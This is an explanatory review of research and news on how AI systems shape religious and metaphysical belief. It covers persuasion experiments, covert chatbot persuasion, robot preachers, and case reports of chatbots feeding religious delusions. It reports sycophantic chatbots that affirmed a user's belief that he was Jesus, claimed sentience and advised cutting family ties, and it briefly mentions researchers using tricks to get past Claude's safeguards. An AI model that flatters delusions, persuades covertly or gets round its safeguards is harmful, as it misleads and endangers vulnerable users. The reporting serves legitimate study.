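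Conversation can have a similar effect. In 2025 Anthropic reported that two copies of Claude, left to talk freely, drifted into profuse gratitude and abstract, meditative language, a state it called the "spiritual bliss" attractor. Lopez-Sola and colleagues had pairs of identical models exchange 60 messages on any subject. Four of the seven models (Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) reached the blissful state, usually within the first half of the dialogue. GPT-4.1 nano, Grok 4.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. Models were more inclined to call nature conscious after any of these dialogues, and also less inclined to explain everything mechanically after the blissful ones.

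People rarely see this state in ordinary use because they ask for a recipe or change the subject. The experiment is more relevant to someone who spends hours discussing the universe with an AI and welcomes every reply. That person's advisor may end up stating different metaphysical views from those an audit would record, since most audits ask a single question in a fresh conversation.

A more invasive experiment changed models' stated belief in God without mentioning religion. Kim, Street and colleagues (July 2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, tested three small open models from Meta and Google. Internally, a model represents text as long lists of numbers, and researchers can look for patterns in them that correspond to an idea. Kim and colleagues compared the numbers when a model affirmed that it was conscious with those when it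 denied this. They then added the difference to the model's numbers while it answered other questions.

On a six-point question where 6 means certainty that God exists, the models' average answer rose from 4.58 to 5.01. Scored on a scale from −1 (no) to +1 (yes), their belief in God rose from +0.03 to +0.52, against a human average of +0.58. Their belief in life after death changed more on that scale, from −0.73 to +0.53, close to the American average of +0.61. The models' initial belief in God looks fairly devout on the first scale and neutral on the second, which is a reason to be cautious about any single number for what a model believes.

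Kim and colleagues also removed the internal pattern that makes models refuse harmful requests, and the models' score for belief in God rose to 4.81. They conclude that safety training, which teaches models not to claim consciousness, suppresses religious belief as a side effect. If so, a company could make its advisor more secular while trying to solve an unrelated problem.

A more mundane explanation is that the added numbers made the models agree with almost anything positive. Their answers also expressed more happiness and hope, and their rating of how far technology has a mind rose from 1.88 to 6.82 out of 10. Their rating for human minds hardly changed, which counts somewhat against this explanation. Kim and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that claims of consciousness cause the other changes. The models were also much smaller than those behind the main AI advisors, and users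 can't make this kind of change by typing a message.

According to Christianity Daily's *Grok AI Affirms Jesus as “Son of God”*, a user of the social network X asked Grok on 1 October 2026 to remove the false gods from an image of Jesus among various deities and religious figures, and Grok kept Jesus. The Catholic Herald's *Grok AI affirms the divinity of Christ* (2026) reports that the original image also contained Thor, Egyptian and Aztec gods, Satan and the founders of other world religions, and had 14 million views. Grok defended its choice and added, "If the people stay quiet, these circuits will still testify", an allusion to Luke 19:40, where Jesus tells the Pharisees that if his disciples were silent, the stones would cry out.

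Grok also cited historical sources for its claims and then said it had no personal faith, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok AI Chatbot Stated Jesus Did Not Qualify as a Fake God* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Warns Against 'Religious Force' in AI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, responded by warning against treating AI as a religious authority.

The request left little room for neutrality, since removing any figure implied that it was a false god. Grok removed all but Jesus, though it could have asked the user which figures to delete. It had not always sided with Christianity. ThePrint's *Grok chooses Sanatan Dharma* describes an earlier reply in which Grok said that as a human it would have chosen Sanatan Dharma, a name for Hinduism, and ended with a Hindu devotional greeting. That reply seems to date from July 2025, shortly after xAI had rewritten Grok's instructions,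 a change that Czopek (2025) describes. Two viral replies can't establish what Grok usually says, but they show that it can endorse different religions on different occasions.

### Systems built for one faith

Some developers build advisors to answer from a particular religious point of view. Magisterium AI, from the Catholic startup Longbeard, draws on a curated library of Catholic doctrine and scholarship. Longbeard's head, Matthew Harvey Sanders, says Magisterium AI has millions of users in 190 countries. Waleed Kadous, who built Ansari for Muslims, worries that general models flatter the individual and neglect the community, so that believers who rely on them will gradually practice their religion more privately.

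Giving an AI advisor a library of religious texts doesn't give its developer full control over the answers. In a typical system, software finds passages relevant to the question and sends them to a general language model, which writes the answer. The passages may be orthodox, but the model still affects the tone and what the answer leaves out. Fanar, a family of Arabic-first models backed by Qatar, goes further because its developers design the models themselves to reflect Islamic values.

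Even within one religion, developers have to choose whose teaching counts. Raza Merchant created hyder.ai for Shia Muslims because general models had plenty of information about Islam but often lacked the context to answer a Shia accurately. In *Is AI really neutral about religion?* (Brown, 2026), Merchant says that when scholars disagree, the system tries to identify who holds which position, so that no single opinion looks binding on everyone. Christopher Helland, a sociologist of religion whom Brown also interviewed, asks whether a group that trains a model to represent its faith shapes how users interpret that faith. Leaving dissenting theologians out of a Catholic AI's library would make the Church look more united than it is, while giving them equal space would make it look more divided than it is.

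### One common slant or many

When users ask for advice without mentioning religion, most will get answers with a similar slant. Most models in the CEFE-AI study brought up religion in about a tenth of their answers, and the outliers have too few users to change the average much. Suppose one advisor mentions religion in 40% of its answers but has only 3% of all use, and the rest mention it in 8%. The average would be 0.03 × 40% + 0.97 × 8%, or about 9%. Israelsen and colleagues cite an estimate that ChatGPT had 77% of the market in 2025, so OpenAI's choices probably matter more than those of all its rivals combined.

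Competition from China may not add much variety. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) reports that American values persist in Chinese models, and in The Economist's survey OpenAI's GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 gave nearly the same answers. But R1 and a later DeepSeek model were at opposite ends of the range from secular to traditional. So a company's new model can differ more from its previous one than from a competitor's. A slant that reverses every year or two would have much less effect over a lifetime than an equally strong one that stayed constant.

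Language could create more lasting differences. The Economist describes a study in which Hannah Waight and colleagues asked models political questions in English and 37 other languages. In languages of countries with little press freedom, the answers were more favourable to the government. Religious answers might also differ between, say, Arabic and Swedish, because people write about God differently in each. The CEFE-AI studies tested the models in English, so they provide little evidence of such differences.

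When people do raise religion, the replies depend on the model, the faith and the user's wording, and most models lean toward supporting whatever change the user has in mind. An advisor with a record of earlier conversations may also suggest prayer to a Baptist who hasn't asked about it, although both CEFE-AI studies used models with no memory of the user. If advisors adapt like this, devout people will get religious answers, and the secular default will mainly reach people who rarely mention religion. These are the unaffiliated and the many nominal believers who might have gone back to a church or mosque in a crisis if someone had suggested it.

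## Experiments on whether AI can change beliefs

Audits record what AI advisors say about religion, but not whether anyone's beliefs change as a result. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to talk to an AI about either a belief or something else, and question both groups before and after. No experiment of this kind appears to have tested belief in God, an afterlife, astrology or the paranormal.

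*Super-intelligence or Superstition* (2024) examined whether people with paranormal beliefs put more trust in an AI's predictions about their own behaviour. They did, but only slightly. People who scored 20 points higher on a scale of paranormal belief, about one standard deviation, rated the predictions 0.4 points more valid on a seven-point scale. The study didn't test whether the predictions changed anyone's paranormal beliefs.

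The case that AI could change religious beliefs therefore rests on analogy, mainly with experiments on conspiracy theories and politics.

### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, found that a short conversation with a chatbot could lastingly weaken belief in a conspiracy theory. Psychologists had often assumed that short conversations could not do this, because believers distrust official sources and can treat contrary evidence as part of the plot. Participants described a theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. The chatbot then argued against those reasons over three rounds, which took 8.4 minutes on average. According to the Los Angeles Times (2024), the effect had not worn off 10 days or two months later. In a repeat with new participants, belief fell by 19.4%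 among people who discussed their theory and by 2.9% among people who chatted about something else.

The same researchers later changed the conversation one element at a time to see what made it work. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, report two experiments with 2,193 American adults. These are some results from the first, in which participants rated their belief from 0 to 100:

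| Version of the conversation | Average drop in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 points |
| AI has instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 points |
| AI keeps its replies short | 13.8 points |
| Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 points |
| AI has to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 points |

Only the ban on evidence clearly weakened the effect. The experiment could have missed differences smaller than about six points, so the other versions may have differed slightly. Still, an AI can evidently change someone's mind without trying to. An AI advisor could weaken a religious belief just by answering a question, if the answer contained strong evidence against it.

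A drop of 11 points is much less than a conversion. In the standard version, 16.5% of the people who had thought their theory more likely true than false ended up thinking it more likely false. Most of the others still believed it, but with less confidence.

Conversation also seems to persuade people better than a fixed list of information. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), AI conversations lowered belief in new conspiracy theories about the shootings of Donald Trump and Charlie Kirk by about seven points compared with unrelated chats, and by about six points compared with such a list. The list resembles a pamphlet, so AI advisors may well persuade individuals more effectively than print did.

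*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), a study of 955 people, is the closest anyone has come to testing whether AI can change religious or paranormal beliefs. Participants who couldn't name a conspiracy theory they believed described some other belief that most experts would reject. GPT-4o then argued against the belief in two rounds. Confidence fell by 10 points for conspiracy theories and by 5 points for the other beliefs. Some of the other beliefs may have concerned astrology or ghosts, but the study gives a single average for all of them.

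The 5-point drop probably overstates the effect a little. Everyone in the study had their belief challenged, so there was no comparison group to measure how much ratings fall when people just answer the question again. In *Just the Facts*, belief fell by 1.4 points among people who had talked about an unrelated subject. The study that found the 5-point drop also left out any belief that didn't conflict with expert consensus, which would presumably exclude belief in God.

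Boissin and colleagues also told half the participants that they were talking to an expert, and many of them assumed the expert was human. The expert label made no clear difference to the results. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* used a similar comparison and concluded that chatbots succeed even though people know they are AI. Neither result suggests that people change their minds because they see AI as a special authority, although *Just the Facts* found somewhat larger effects among people who trusted AI more.

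### Arguing people into conspiracy theories

AI can also make people more confident in a theory that is almost certainly false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about. An AI then argued either for the theory or against it, with the direction chosen at random. The table shows the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100:

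| AI system | Arguing against the theory | Arguing for it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | −12.9 | +11.9 |
| GPT-4o with instructions to argue truthfully | −11.0 | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −17.1 | +23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3 | +16.1 |
| Grok 4 | −18.5 | +20.9 |

GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories and argued against them instead, so belief fell by 14 points even when the model was told to raise it. In the experiments with GPT-4o, participants thought the AI that argued for their theory had stronger arguments than the one that argued against it. When a second conversation corrected the false claims, belief dropped below its starting level.

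Instructions to be truthful helped because nearly all the theories were false, so the AI had few accurate arguments for them. The same instructions would do much less to restrain an AI that argued about God. It could argue for belief from the order of nature, or against belief from the suffering of children, without saying anything false. Arguing for a conspiracy theory raised belief in it by 5 to 12 points even in the quarter of conversations where the AI's claims were most accurate, because carefully selected true statements can mislead.

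If these results apply to religion, AI has no built-in tendency to make people less religious. Whether it made people more or less religious would depend on the system's instructions and on what the user wanted to hear.

### Political opinions

Politics is in some ways closer to religion than conspiracy theories are, because political disagreements are about values as well as facts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, then had a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, AI moved average agreement by about 14 points toward the side it argued for. Elite competitive debaters, who had eight hours of paid preparation, moved it by 8.3 points, and ordinary people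 by 4.7.

AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. It made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation. When the researchers limited its messages to human length and speed, it made about 12, and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. In a conversation about religion, an AI could list dozens of supposed contradictions in a scripture, or supposedly fulfilled prophecies, faster than the user could check them.

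These effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later. Among those who replied, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Participants in these experiments knew which topic they had to discuss. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether an AI can persuade people who talk to it about whatever they like. The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some participants' chatbots to argue against the person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. These chatbots could bring up the subject only when a conversation offered a natural opening,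 such as a question about jobs or money. Another group used the ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert argument changed the share supporting a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. The 21-point change reflects people who switched between supporting and not supporting the payment. Average opinion moved by about half a point on a five-point scale, or 12% of the scale's length, close to what Hackenburg and colleagues found immediately after their conversations.

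The covert effect was weak partly because the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had added news stories and suggested topics to create more openings. Even among people who did receive the arguments, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect less than a fifth as large as that of the open conversation. The covert remarks were short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in open conversations. They also tended to come in the middle of a conversation about something else.

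The estimate of 1 point is imprecise, with a margin of error from 1.6 points in the wrong direction to 3.7 points in the intended direction. A more sensitive measure, based on three questions, did show a small effect. Reliably detecting a one-point shift in support with this design would take about 37,000 people, and this experiment ended with 2,566.

### Advisors that do not set out to persuade

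The difference between 1 point and 21 matters for religion because an ordinary AI advisor has no instructions to convert anyone. When it answers a question about grief or marriage without mentioning prayer, it presents no argument, so its influence in that conversation should be closer to that of the covert remarks, and may be even weaker. The effects measured in experiments where an AI spends 15 minutes attacking someone's opinion are much larger than the effect such an answer can have.

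Some differences could make the secular default more powerful than the covert remarks, though. It affects most conversations about personal troubles rather than 3.4% of all conversations, and it can continue for years. It is also harder to notice. Participants who received the covert arguments were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it, but few people would react the same way to an answer that doesn't mention God.

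It is uncertain whether small influences add up over time. Velez and colleagues found no sign that the covert effect grew from week to week, and people whose conversations offered more openings for the arguments were no more persuaded than others. This counts against the idea that each exposure adds to the effect. But the Brazilian soap operas worked over years by changing what people regarded as a normal family, and their eight-week study of opinions about a policy couldn't detect a change like that.

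A user who asks whether the resurrection happened has started a conversation about religion. This is more like the open conversation in the experiment, except that the advisor will usually present several views. *Just the Facts* suggests that if the evidence in the answer mostly favoured one side, it would be about as persuasive whether or not the advisor intended to persuade. A balanced answer would probably change the user's view much less.

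Timing also explains part of the contrast. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, but measured that of the covert remarks at the end of the eight weeks, when many of the remarks were days or weeks old. If the open conversation's effect faded as much as AI's did in the British experiments, it would shrink from 21 points to about 3 within a year.

### Robot preachers

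Experiments in places of worship point to a weakness of AI that the political studies don't show. In *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment*, Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023) first studied Kodaiji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto where a robot called Mindar gives sermons. They questioned 398 visitors who had just heard either Mindar or a human preacher, paid each 1,000 yen, and invited them to donate some of it to the temple. Of those who had heard the robot, 68% donated, compared with 80% of those who had heard a human.

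Visitors had not been randomly assigned to the two preachers. Of those who had heard Mindar, 39% believed in God, compared with 62% of those who had heard the other preacher. The two sermons also differed. The gap in donations remained after adjustments for belief and earlier gifts, but the two groups of visitors may have differed in other ways.

The researchers therefore ran a better-controlled experiment at a Taoist temple in Singapore. They randomly assigned each day a robot or human preacher, and both delivered the same text from the Tao Te Ching. Visitors who heard the robot found it much less credible than those who heard the human found him, donated about a quarter less, and were less willing to hand out leaflets for the temple. The experiment lasted only two weeks, so a few unusual days could have skewed the result, even with 239 visitors.

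In an online study, 274 American Christians read a sermon that Jackson had written. Those who thought an AI had written it found it less credible, according to Cosmos, an Australian science magazine. The participants saw no robot, so a robot's odd appearance can't explain the whole effect.

Jackson and colleagues explain their results with a theory about how religions spread. People copy a belief more readily from someone who makes sacrifices for it, since few would fast or remain celibate for a god they didn't believe in. A robot can't believe anything or give anything up, so its sermon gives no such evidence of sincerity. This would also explain why it mattered who gave the sermon but hardly mattered who argued against a conspiracy theory. Listeners can judge a claim about the moon landing without knowing whether the speaker is sincere, but they need to know that to judge a claim that prayer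 has changed the speaker's life.

If the theory is right, AI may be better at weakening faith with evidence than at building it by example. The experiments are far from proving this. They measured donations and other signs of commitment, not belief in God. None of the comparisons at the temples included visitors who had heard no sermon, so the human preachers may have made people more generous than usual while the robots had no effect. AI can also raise money. In another experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, people gave an average of 21 pence more out of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI, compared with 7 pence more after talking to a professional fundraiser. Donors may care less about a fundraiser's sincerity than worshippers do about a preacher's.

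An AI advisor also differs from a preacher because it usually explains a religion to someone who has asked about it, and doesn't claim to practise it. Zheng and colleagues found that religious people were more open than others to moral advice from AI, which suggests that they don't reject AI as a source on everything important.

### Trust in spiritual and scientific sources

People's trust in a source also depends on the subject. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) compared AI models with people who had taken part in earlier experiments. It shows how people and models judge claims they can't check, but it doesn't measure persuasion, because nobody in the study talked to an AI.

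The first comparison used vague, New Age statements about topics such as the cosmos, faith and empathy. People in 24 countries had rated the credibility, from 1 to 7, of a statement that they believed came from either a physicist or a spiritual leader. In the sample Guan used, the average rating was 4.34 for the physicist and 3.69 for the spiritual leader. Most of the models rated the spiritual leader higher. The human ratings indicate that scientific authority adds credibility even to spiritual language, so an AI advisor that people associate with science might gain some credibility on spiritual subjects. The experiment used only two such statements, neither from a particular religion, so the result may not apply to established doctrines.

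In the second comparison, people who held a religious or scientific belief learned that a trusted expert who shared it couldn't explain how it worked. When the expert called this "a mystery", their confidence fell by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale for religious beliefs and by 1.13 for scientific ones. Guan then gave descriptions of the same people to six models and told the models to answer as those people would. The models predicted a large loss of confidence in science but almost none in religion. An AI advisor might therefore call the Trinity a mystery to be respectful to a believer, and weaken the believer's confidence without predicting that it would.

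Models also seem unlikely to treat a reliable person as a source of knowledge about spirits. Guan invented a village where one man's forecasts of the river level were right 18 times out of 20 and another's only 10 times. Five of the six models rated a natural explanation of a local event 18 to 30 points more believable, on a 100-point scale, when it came from the better forecaster. For explanations that involved spirits, the difference was never more than 6 points. When Guan told the models that spirits existed in this village, one of the five did extend its trust in the better forecaster to spiritual explanations, but the other four still mostly did not.

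Guan's study also casts doubt on Kim and colleagues' finding that models express more belief in God when researchers make them claim to be conscious. When Guan tried the method on two other small models, it made them more inclined to agree that they had feelings, but almost as inclined to agree that they held a passport. This supports the more mundane explanation that the method makes models agree with almost anything.

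### Whether religious belief responds to argument

Applying the persuasion experiments to religion assumes that arguments can change religious beliefs. Arguments can change at least one metaphysical belief. In *Free to help*, a 2017 experiment that didn't involve AI, material against free will lowered people's belief in it by 8.9 points on a 100-point scale, which is similar to the effect of an AI conversation on belief in a conspiracy theory. But few people grow up in a community organized around free will, as many do around religion. The experiment also suggests that religion might provide some protection against the effects of such material. The material made nonreligious participants less generous, but this effect did not appear among religious participants. One possible explanation discussed in the study is that religious people are less open to scientific evidence.

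In the conspiracy experiments, the AI changed beliefs mainly by presenting evidence, and an AI has much less evidence to offer on whether God exists. It can address a moon-landing conspiracy theory's claims about photographs, rockets and rocks in detail, but no photograph or rock sample would settle whether God created the universe. In *Just the Facts*, the AI's effect shrank by about two-thirds when it had to argue without evidence or reasoning. A philosophical case for or against God does involve reasoning, so its effect might fall between the full effect and this smaller one.

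Many religions also make claims about history and nature, and an AI can offer evidence on these. It can explain to someone who believes the Earth is 6,000 years old how geologists date rocks, or to someone who thinks Moses wrote all of Genesis why many scholars disagree. A believer who accepted these points could still believe in God and might just read the Bible less literally. Factual answers are therefore most likely to change what kind of religion people hold, more than whether they believe at all. But the same answer could do far more damage to the faith of someone raised to think that it all depends on a literal reading.

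### Identity and community

Religious beliefs may also resist argument because so much else depends on them. In the science magazine Nautilus, Kerem Oktar, a cognitive scientist at Princeton, makes this objection to the conspiracy research. Some beliefs are "functional", in that they tie people to their community, so a person who gives one up could lose friends.

*Just the Facts* provides some evidence against this objection. The researchers asked participants how many of the people close to them agreed with their theory. Even among the quarter who reported the most agreement, the conversation lowered belief by about 7 points more than an unrelated chat did. Confidence fell by 9.8 points among people who considered the theory very important to their understanding of the world and by 14.7 points among other people, a difference that could be due to chance. More religious participants were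 about as easy to persuade as anyone else, and Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found the same.

But these religious participants were discussing conspiracy theories, not their faith. Religion can affect whom someone marries, how they raise their children and where they will be buried, whereas a theory about the moon landing usually doesn't. A devout person who loses their faith may face a painful conversation with a spouse or parents, and some will avoid the subject for that reason. Participants in the experiments therefore felt much less social pressure to keep their beliefs than many believers would feel about their religion.

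People also resist sources that they think oppose their side. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, found that when ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics in conversation, it was less persuasive if they thought it was politically biased. Believers who thought AI advisors were hostile to religion would probably discount their arguments too. They would have less reason to be wary of advice on sleep or grief that happened to leave religion out.

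Community may protect belonging and practice better than belief. A man who privately decides there is no afterlife can keep singing in the choir and calling himself a Methodist, perhaps for the rest of his life, though his children might notice how little he talks about heaven.

### Who chooses these conversations

Nearly everyone in these experiments was paid to take part, and the researchers usually chose the topic or asked for a belief to challenge. Ordinary users choose their own topics and seldom choose politics. According to Velez and colleagues, elections and voting came up in only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, five weeks before national elections. Requests about religion make up a similarly small share of messages to ChatGPT, which limits how many people's beliefs open argument could change.

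*Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online discussions, describes users who tested religious doctrines against an AI's answers and treated those answers as a logical authority. It also quotes a Christian who worried about starting "to turn to ChatGPT more than to God". The discussions don't show how common this is, since people who post about such experiences are unlikely to be typical.

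People who choose to discuss religion could be easier or harder to influence than average. Velez and colleagues expect people who bring up politics to be hard to persuade because they already have firm opinions. Many people who ask about religion are probably firm believers who want help with a passage of scripture. Others may ask because they have begun to doubt, or because a death in the family has made them wonder about an afterlife for the first time in years. An AI's answer could matter a lot to these people, even if they are a small minority.

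In most of the experiments, the AI opposed what the participant believed, whereas most AI advisors tend to support whatever religious change the user proposes. The study by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues is a closer match, because its participants were unsure what to believe and the AI pushed them one way or the other. Their beliefs moved by similar amounts in both directions. A wavering Catholic might become more devout after asking an AI for reasons to stay, or become an atheist after asking for reasons to leave.

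### How long the effects last

Belief in conspiracy theories stayed lower for at least two months, but most of the effect on political opinions had faded within a year. The reason for the difference isn't clear. The political follow-up came later, so the effect on conspiracy beliefs may eventually fade too. Another possible reason is that people keep hearing arguments from both sides about taxes and immigration, while someone who believes an obscure conspiracy theory may hear nothing more about it.

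An active churchgoer is more like the voter in this respect. A churchgoer who has doubts about the resurrection after talking to an AI may hear a sermon on it the following Sunday, say the creed with the congregation and feel the doubts recede. A person with no religion who becomes curious about God after such a conversation returns to friends who rarely mention God. In both cases, familiar surroundings would tend to restore the original belief. Frequent conversations might prevent this, but the only long experiment found no sign that repetition increased the effect.

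A brief effect could still have lasting consequences if it led to a decision. Suppose a student away from home for the first time asks an AI about the problem of evil and, with some new doubts, doesn't join the campus church that week. She makes friends elsewhere and misses the company that would have revived her faith. A year later she may no longer believe, even if she has forgotten every argument the AI gave her. Similarly, a lonely student whom an AI encouraged to visit a congregation could make friends there and come to believe. Experiments that only measure people's opinions again some months later can't identify such cases, because they don't record what people did in the meantime.

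## Case reports of conversion, delusion and new AI-centred beliefs

Case reports can follow one person for months, sometimes with complete chat logs, so they can record changes that an experiment would miss. They mostly come from journalists, lawyers and support groups, who tend to hear about the most dramatic cases.

### Coming to a faith, or leaving one

In July 2025 CNN reported on a car mechanic in Idaho who credited ChatGPT with a spiritual awakening. He had first used it for help at work. After a conversation about religion, the chatbot took the name Lumina and called him a "spark bearer", and he came to believe he had a mission to awaken others. He said he felt more at peace, while his wife worried about his grip on reality and their marriage.

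Beth Singler, an anthropologist at the University of Zurich who studies digital religion, writes that every week people send her examples of "spiritual artificial consciousnesses" that they believe they have met in ordinary chatbots. She and Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics, once used simple tricks to get past Claude's safeguards and draw it into talk about the end of the world. But it is also easy to find people who saw deep significance in a chatbot's answers without using any tricks.

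There seems to be no equally well-documented account of an AI leading someone out of a faith. The nearest examples are the people in online discussions who tested religious doctrines against an AI's answers. AI may weaken faith more often than people report, because a man who slowly stops praying after asking a chatbot about Noah's flood may tell nobody, while a convert has a story that other believers want to hear. Converts can also be wrong about what changed their minds, since someone who has been thinking about God for years may credit the most recent conversation.

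### The Lines lawsuit

In July 2026 Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI. He alleges that its GPT-4o model fed weeks of religious delusion that ended in his suicide attempt. This account comes mainly from his lawyers' filing, Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), and its allegations remain unproven.

Lines had a brain injury from an assault in 2013, and doctors diagnosed him with bipolar disorder in 2024. He first used ChatGPT for meal plans and powerlifting advice. By autumn 2024 he was telling it about his diagnosis and medication, and later he began asking about scripture and Mormonism, although he was not religious. In February 2025 he had a manic episode on a flight that forced the plane to divert to Denver. When he described this to ChatGPT, it allegedly treated the episode as a supernatural summons rather than a medical problem.

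On 1 March Lines wrote that he believed he was the "son of man", a title Jesus uses in the Gospels, but could not really believe it and felt lost and alone. ChatGPT replied that he might be "being prepared for something". When he worried that this was a delusion, it suggested "a powerful spiritual awakening" and possibly a divine calling, and said Moses and John the Baptist had also doubted. It later encouraged him to see strange reactions from people and institutions as possible confirmation. According to Ars Technica's *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus* (2026), Lines first believed that he was Jesus and then that ChatGPT was God.

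Lines's lawyers had reason to choose excerpts that help his case. InternetUA's *ChatGPT переконував чоловіка, що він Ісус* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Ars Technica report, mentions that the chatbot did advise him to seek professional help in some conversations. OpenAI responded that it trains its models to direct people who express thoughts of self-harm to real-world support, according to Dunya News' *California man sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT worsened his mental illness* (2026).

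Lines also had a manic episode before he told ChatGPT that he was the son of man. People with severe mental illness believed they were Jesus long before chatbots existed, and in 1959 the psychologist Milton Rokeach brought together three such men at a hospital in Michigan. ChatGPT may have strengthened or prolonged Lines's delusion, but nobody can observe how the same weeks would have gone without it.

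Other cases involve people with no known history of mental illness. *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT convinced user he could 'bend time,' leading to psychosis* (Steakin, 2025) describes a Wisconsin man who spent more than 60 days in hospital. Eugene Torres, an accountant who had started using a chatbot for office work, came to believe within weeks that he was trapped in a false universe. His belief was metaphysical rather than religious, and many healthy people enjoy discussing a milder version, the idea that the universe is a simulation.

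### How a conversation can feed a delusion

The suspected mechanism starts with sycophancy. A user mentions a tentative idea, the chatbot agrees, and the user returns with a more confident version, which the chatbot also supports. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated this process with a perfectly rational user who was undecided between two claims, one true and one false. In each round the user stated an opinion, the chatbot replied with a piece of evidence, and the user updated by the rules of probability. Each piece of evidence favoured one claim over the other by 3 to 2, so a reply that supported the false claim changed the user's odds on it as follows:

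new odds = old odds × 1.5

A simulated user who starts out 50% sure of a false claim and hears only support for it becomes 60% sure after one reply, 69% after two and more than 99% after twelve. An impartial chatbot rarely causes this, because it picks evidence at random and more of the evidence supports the true claim. A sycophantic one picks or invents evidence for whatever the user has just said. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the simulated users became at least 99% sure of the false claim. Limiting the chatbot to true statements, or warning users about sycophancy, reduced the problem but did not remove it.

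Real people differ from these simulated users, who had no other source of information and treated every reply as fresh evidence, but the simulation shows that a person doesn't have to be foolish to end up with a delusion. Fully sycophantic chatbots made the other half of the users certain of the true claim, which suggests that sycophancy could push a whole population's beliefs apart without favouring either side.

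The second part of the mechanism is chatbots' fluency in spiritual language. Because they learn from religious texts, they can use the language of prophecy to respond to a user who believes he is a prophet. In TechRadar's *Why some people are treating ChatGPT like a God* (2025), Singler explains that users can steer a model into spiritual conversations, and that what it says then seems to confirm the spiritual stories it learned from. Models left to talk to each other also tend to drift into mystical language. This style is especially risky because it can turn doubt into confirmation. Someone who doubts his own theory of physics may have found a mistake in it, but someone who doubts his calling can seem more like a real prophet, because the Bible has many reluctant prophets, such as Moses.

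A chatbot's memory of earlier chats may keep a delusion going from one conversation to the next, but the evidence for this is weaker. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned some users a model that could draw on their earlier chats. This had little effect on most outcomes over four weeks. However, the participants came from the general population, and memory could matter more for someone who is already ill and has told a chatbot about a divine mission.

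Finally, chatbot conversations are private, so they lack an outside check. A friend who hears someone claim to be the son of man will probably look alarmed, and a pastor may call the family. Religious institutions also have procedures for testing claims of revelation, and Catholic bishops can spend years investigating a reported apparition. Chandra and colleagues recount that Torres cut ties with his family on his chatbot's advice. This removed the people most likely to disagree with the chatbot.

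Chat logs broadly fit this account. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm. They labelled the messages with an AI, which agreed with human judgement 78% of the time. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5% of their messages and presented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. One user tried to create a church and wrote at length as a prophet who would unite figures from various religions.

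Moore and colleagues did not analyse ordinary conversations for comparison, so these percentages may not be unusual. They also excluded logs with no sign of delusion, so their study can't show how often long conversations lead to delusion.

Newer models may be safer. Most of the conversations in these logs were with GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a test of several versions of ChatGPT, one reviewer noted that GPT-4o's replies included claims to be conscious and the request "stay with me". Another found that GPT-5 calmed the user's more delusional impulses. But some GPT-5 replies both corrected a false belief and encouraged it.

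### Groups that treat AI as sacred

Some groups share religious ideas about AI. Theta Noir, an artists' collective founded in 2020, awaits a superintelligence that it calls MENA. It has a manifesto, paid memberships and an online shop, though its founder denies that money is the aim. *AI nature cult* (2026) describes MENA as a new deity, potentially all-knowing, powerful and benevolent, and closely tied to the natural world. The group believes AI will reveal hidden connections between people and other living things, but it has no theory of how.

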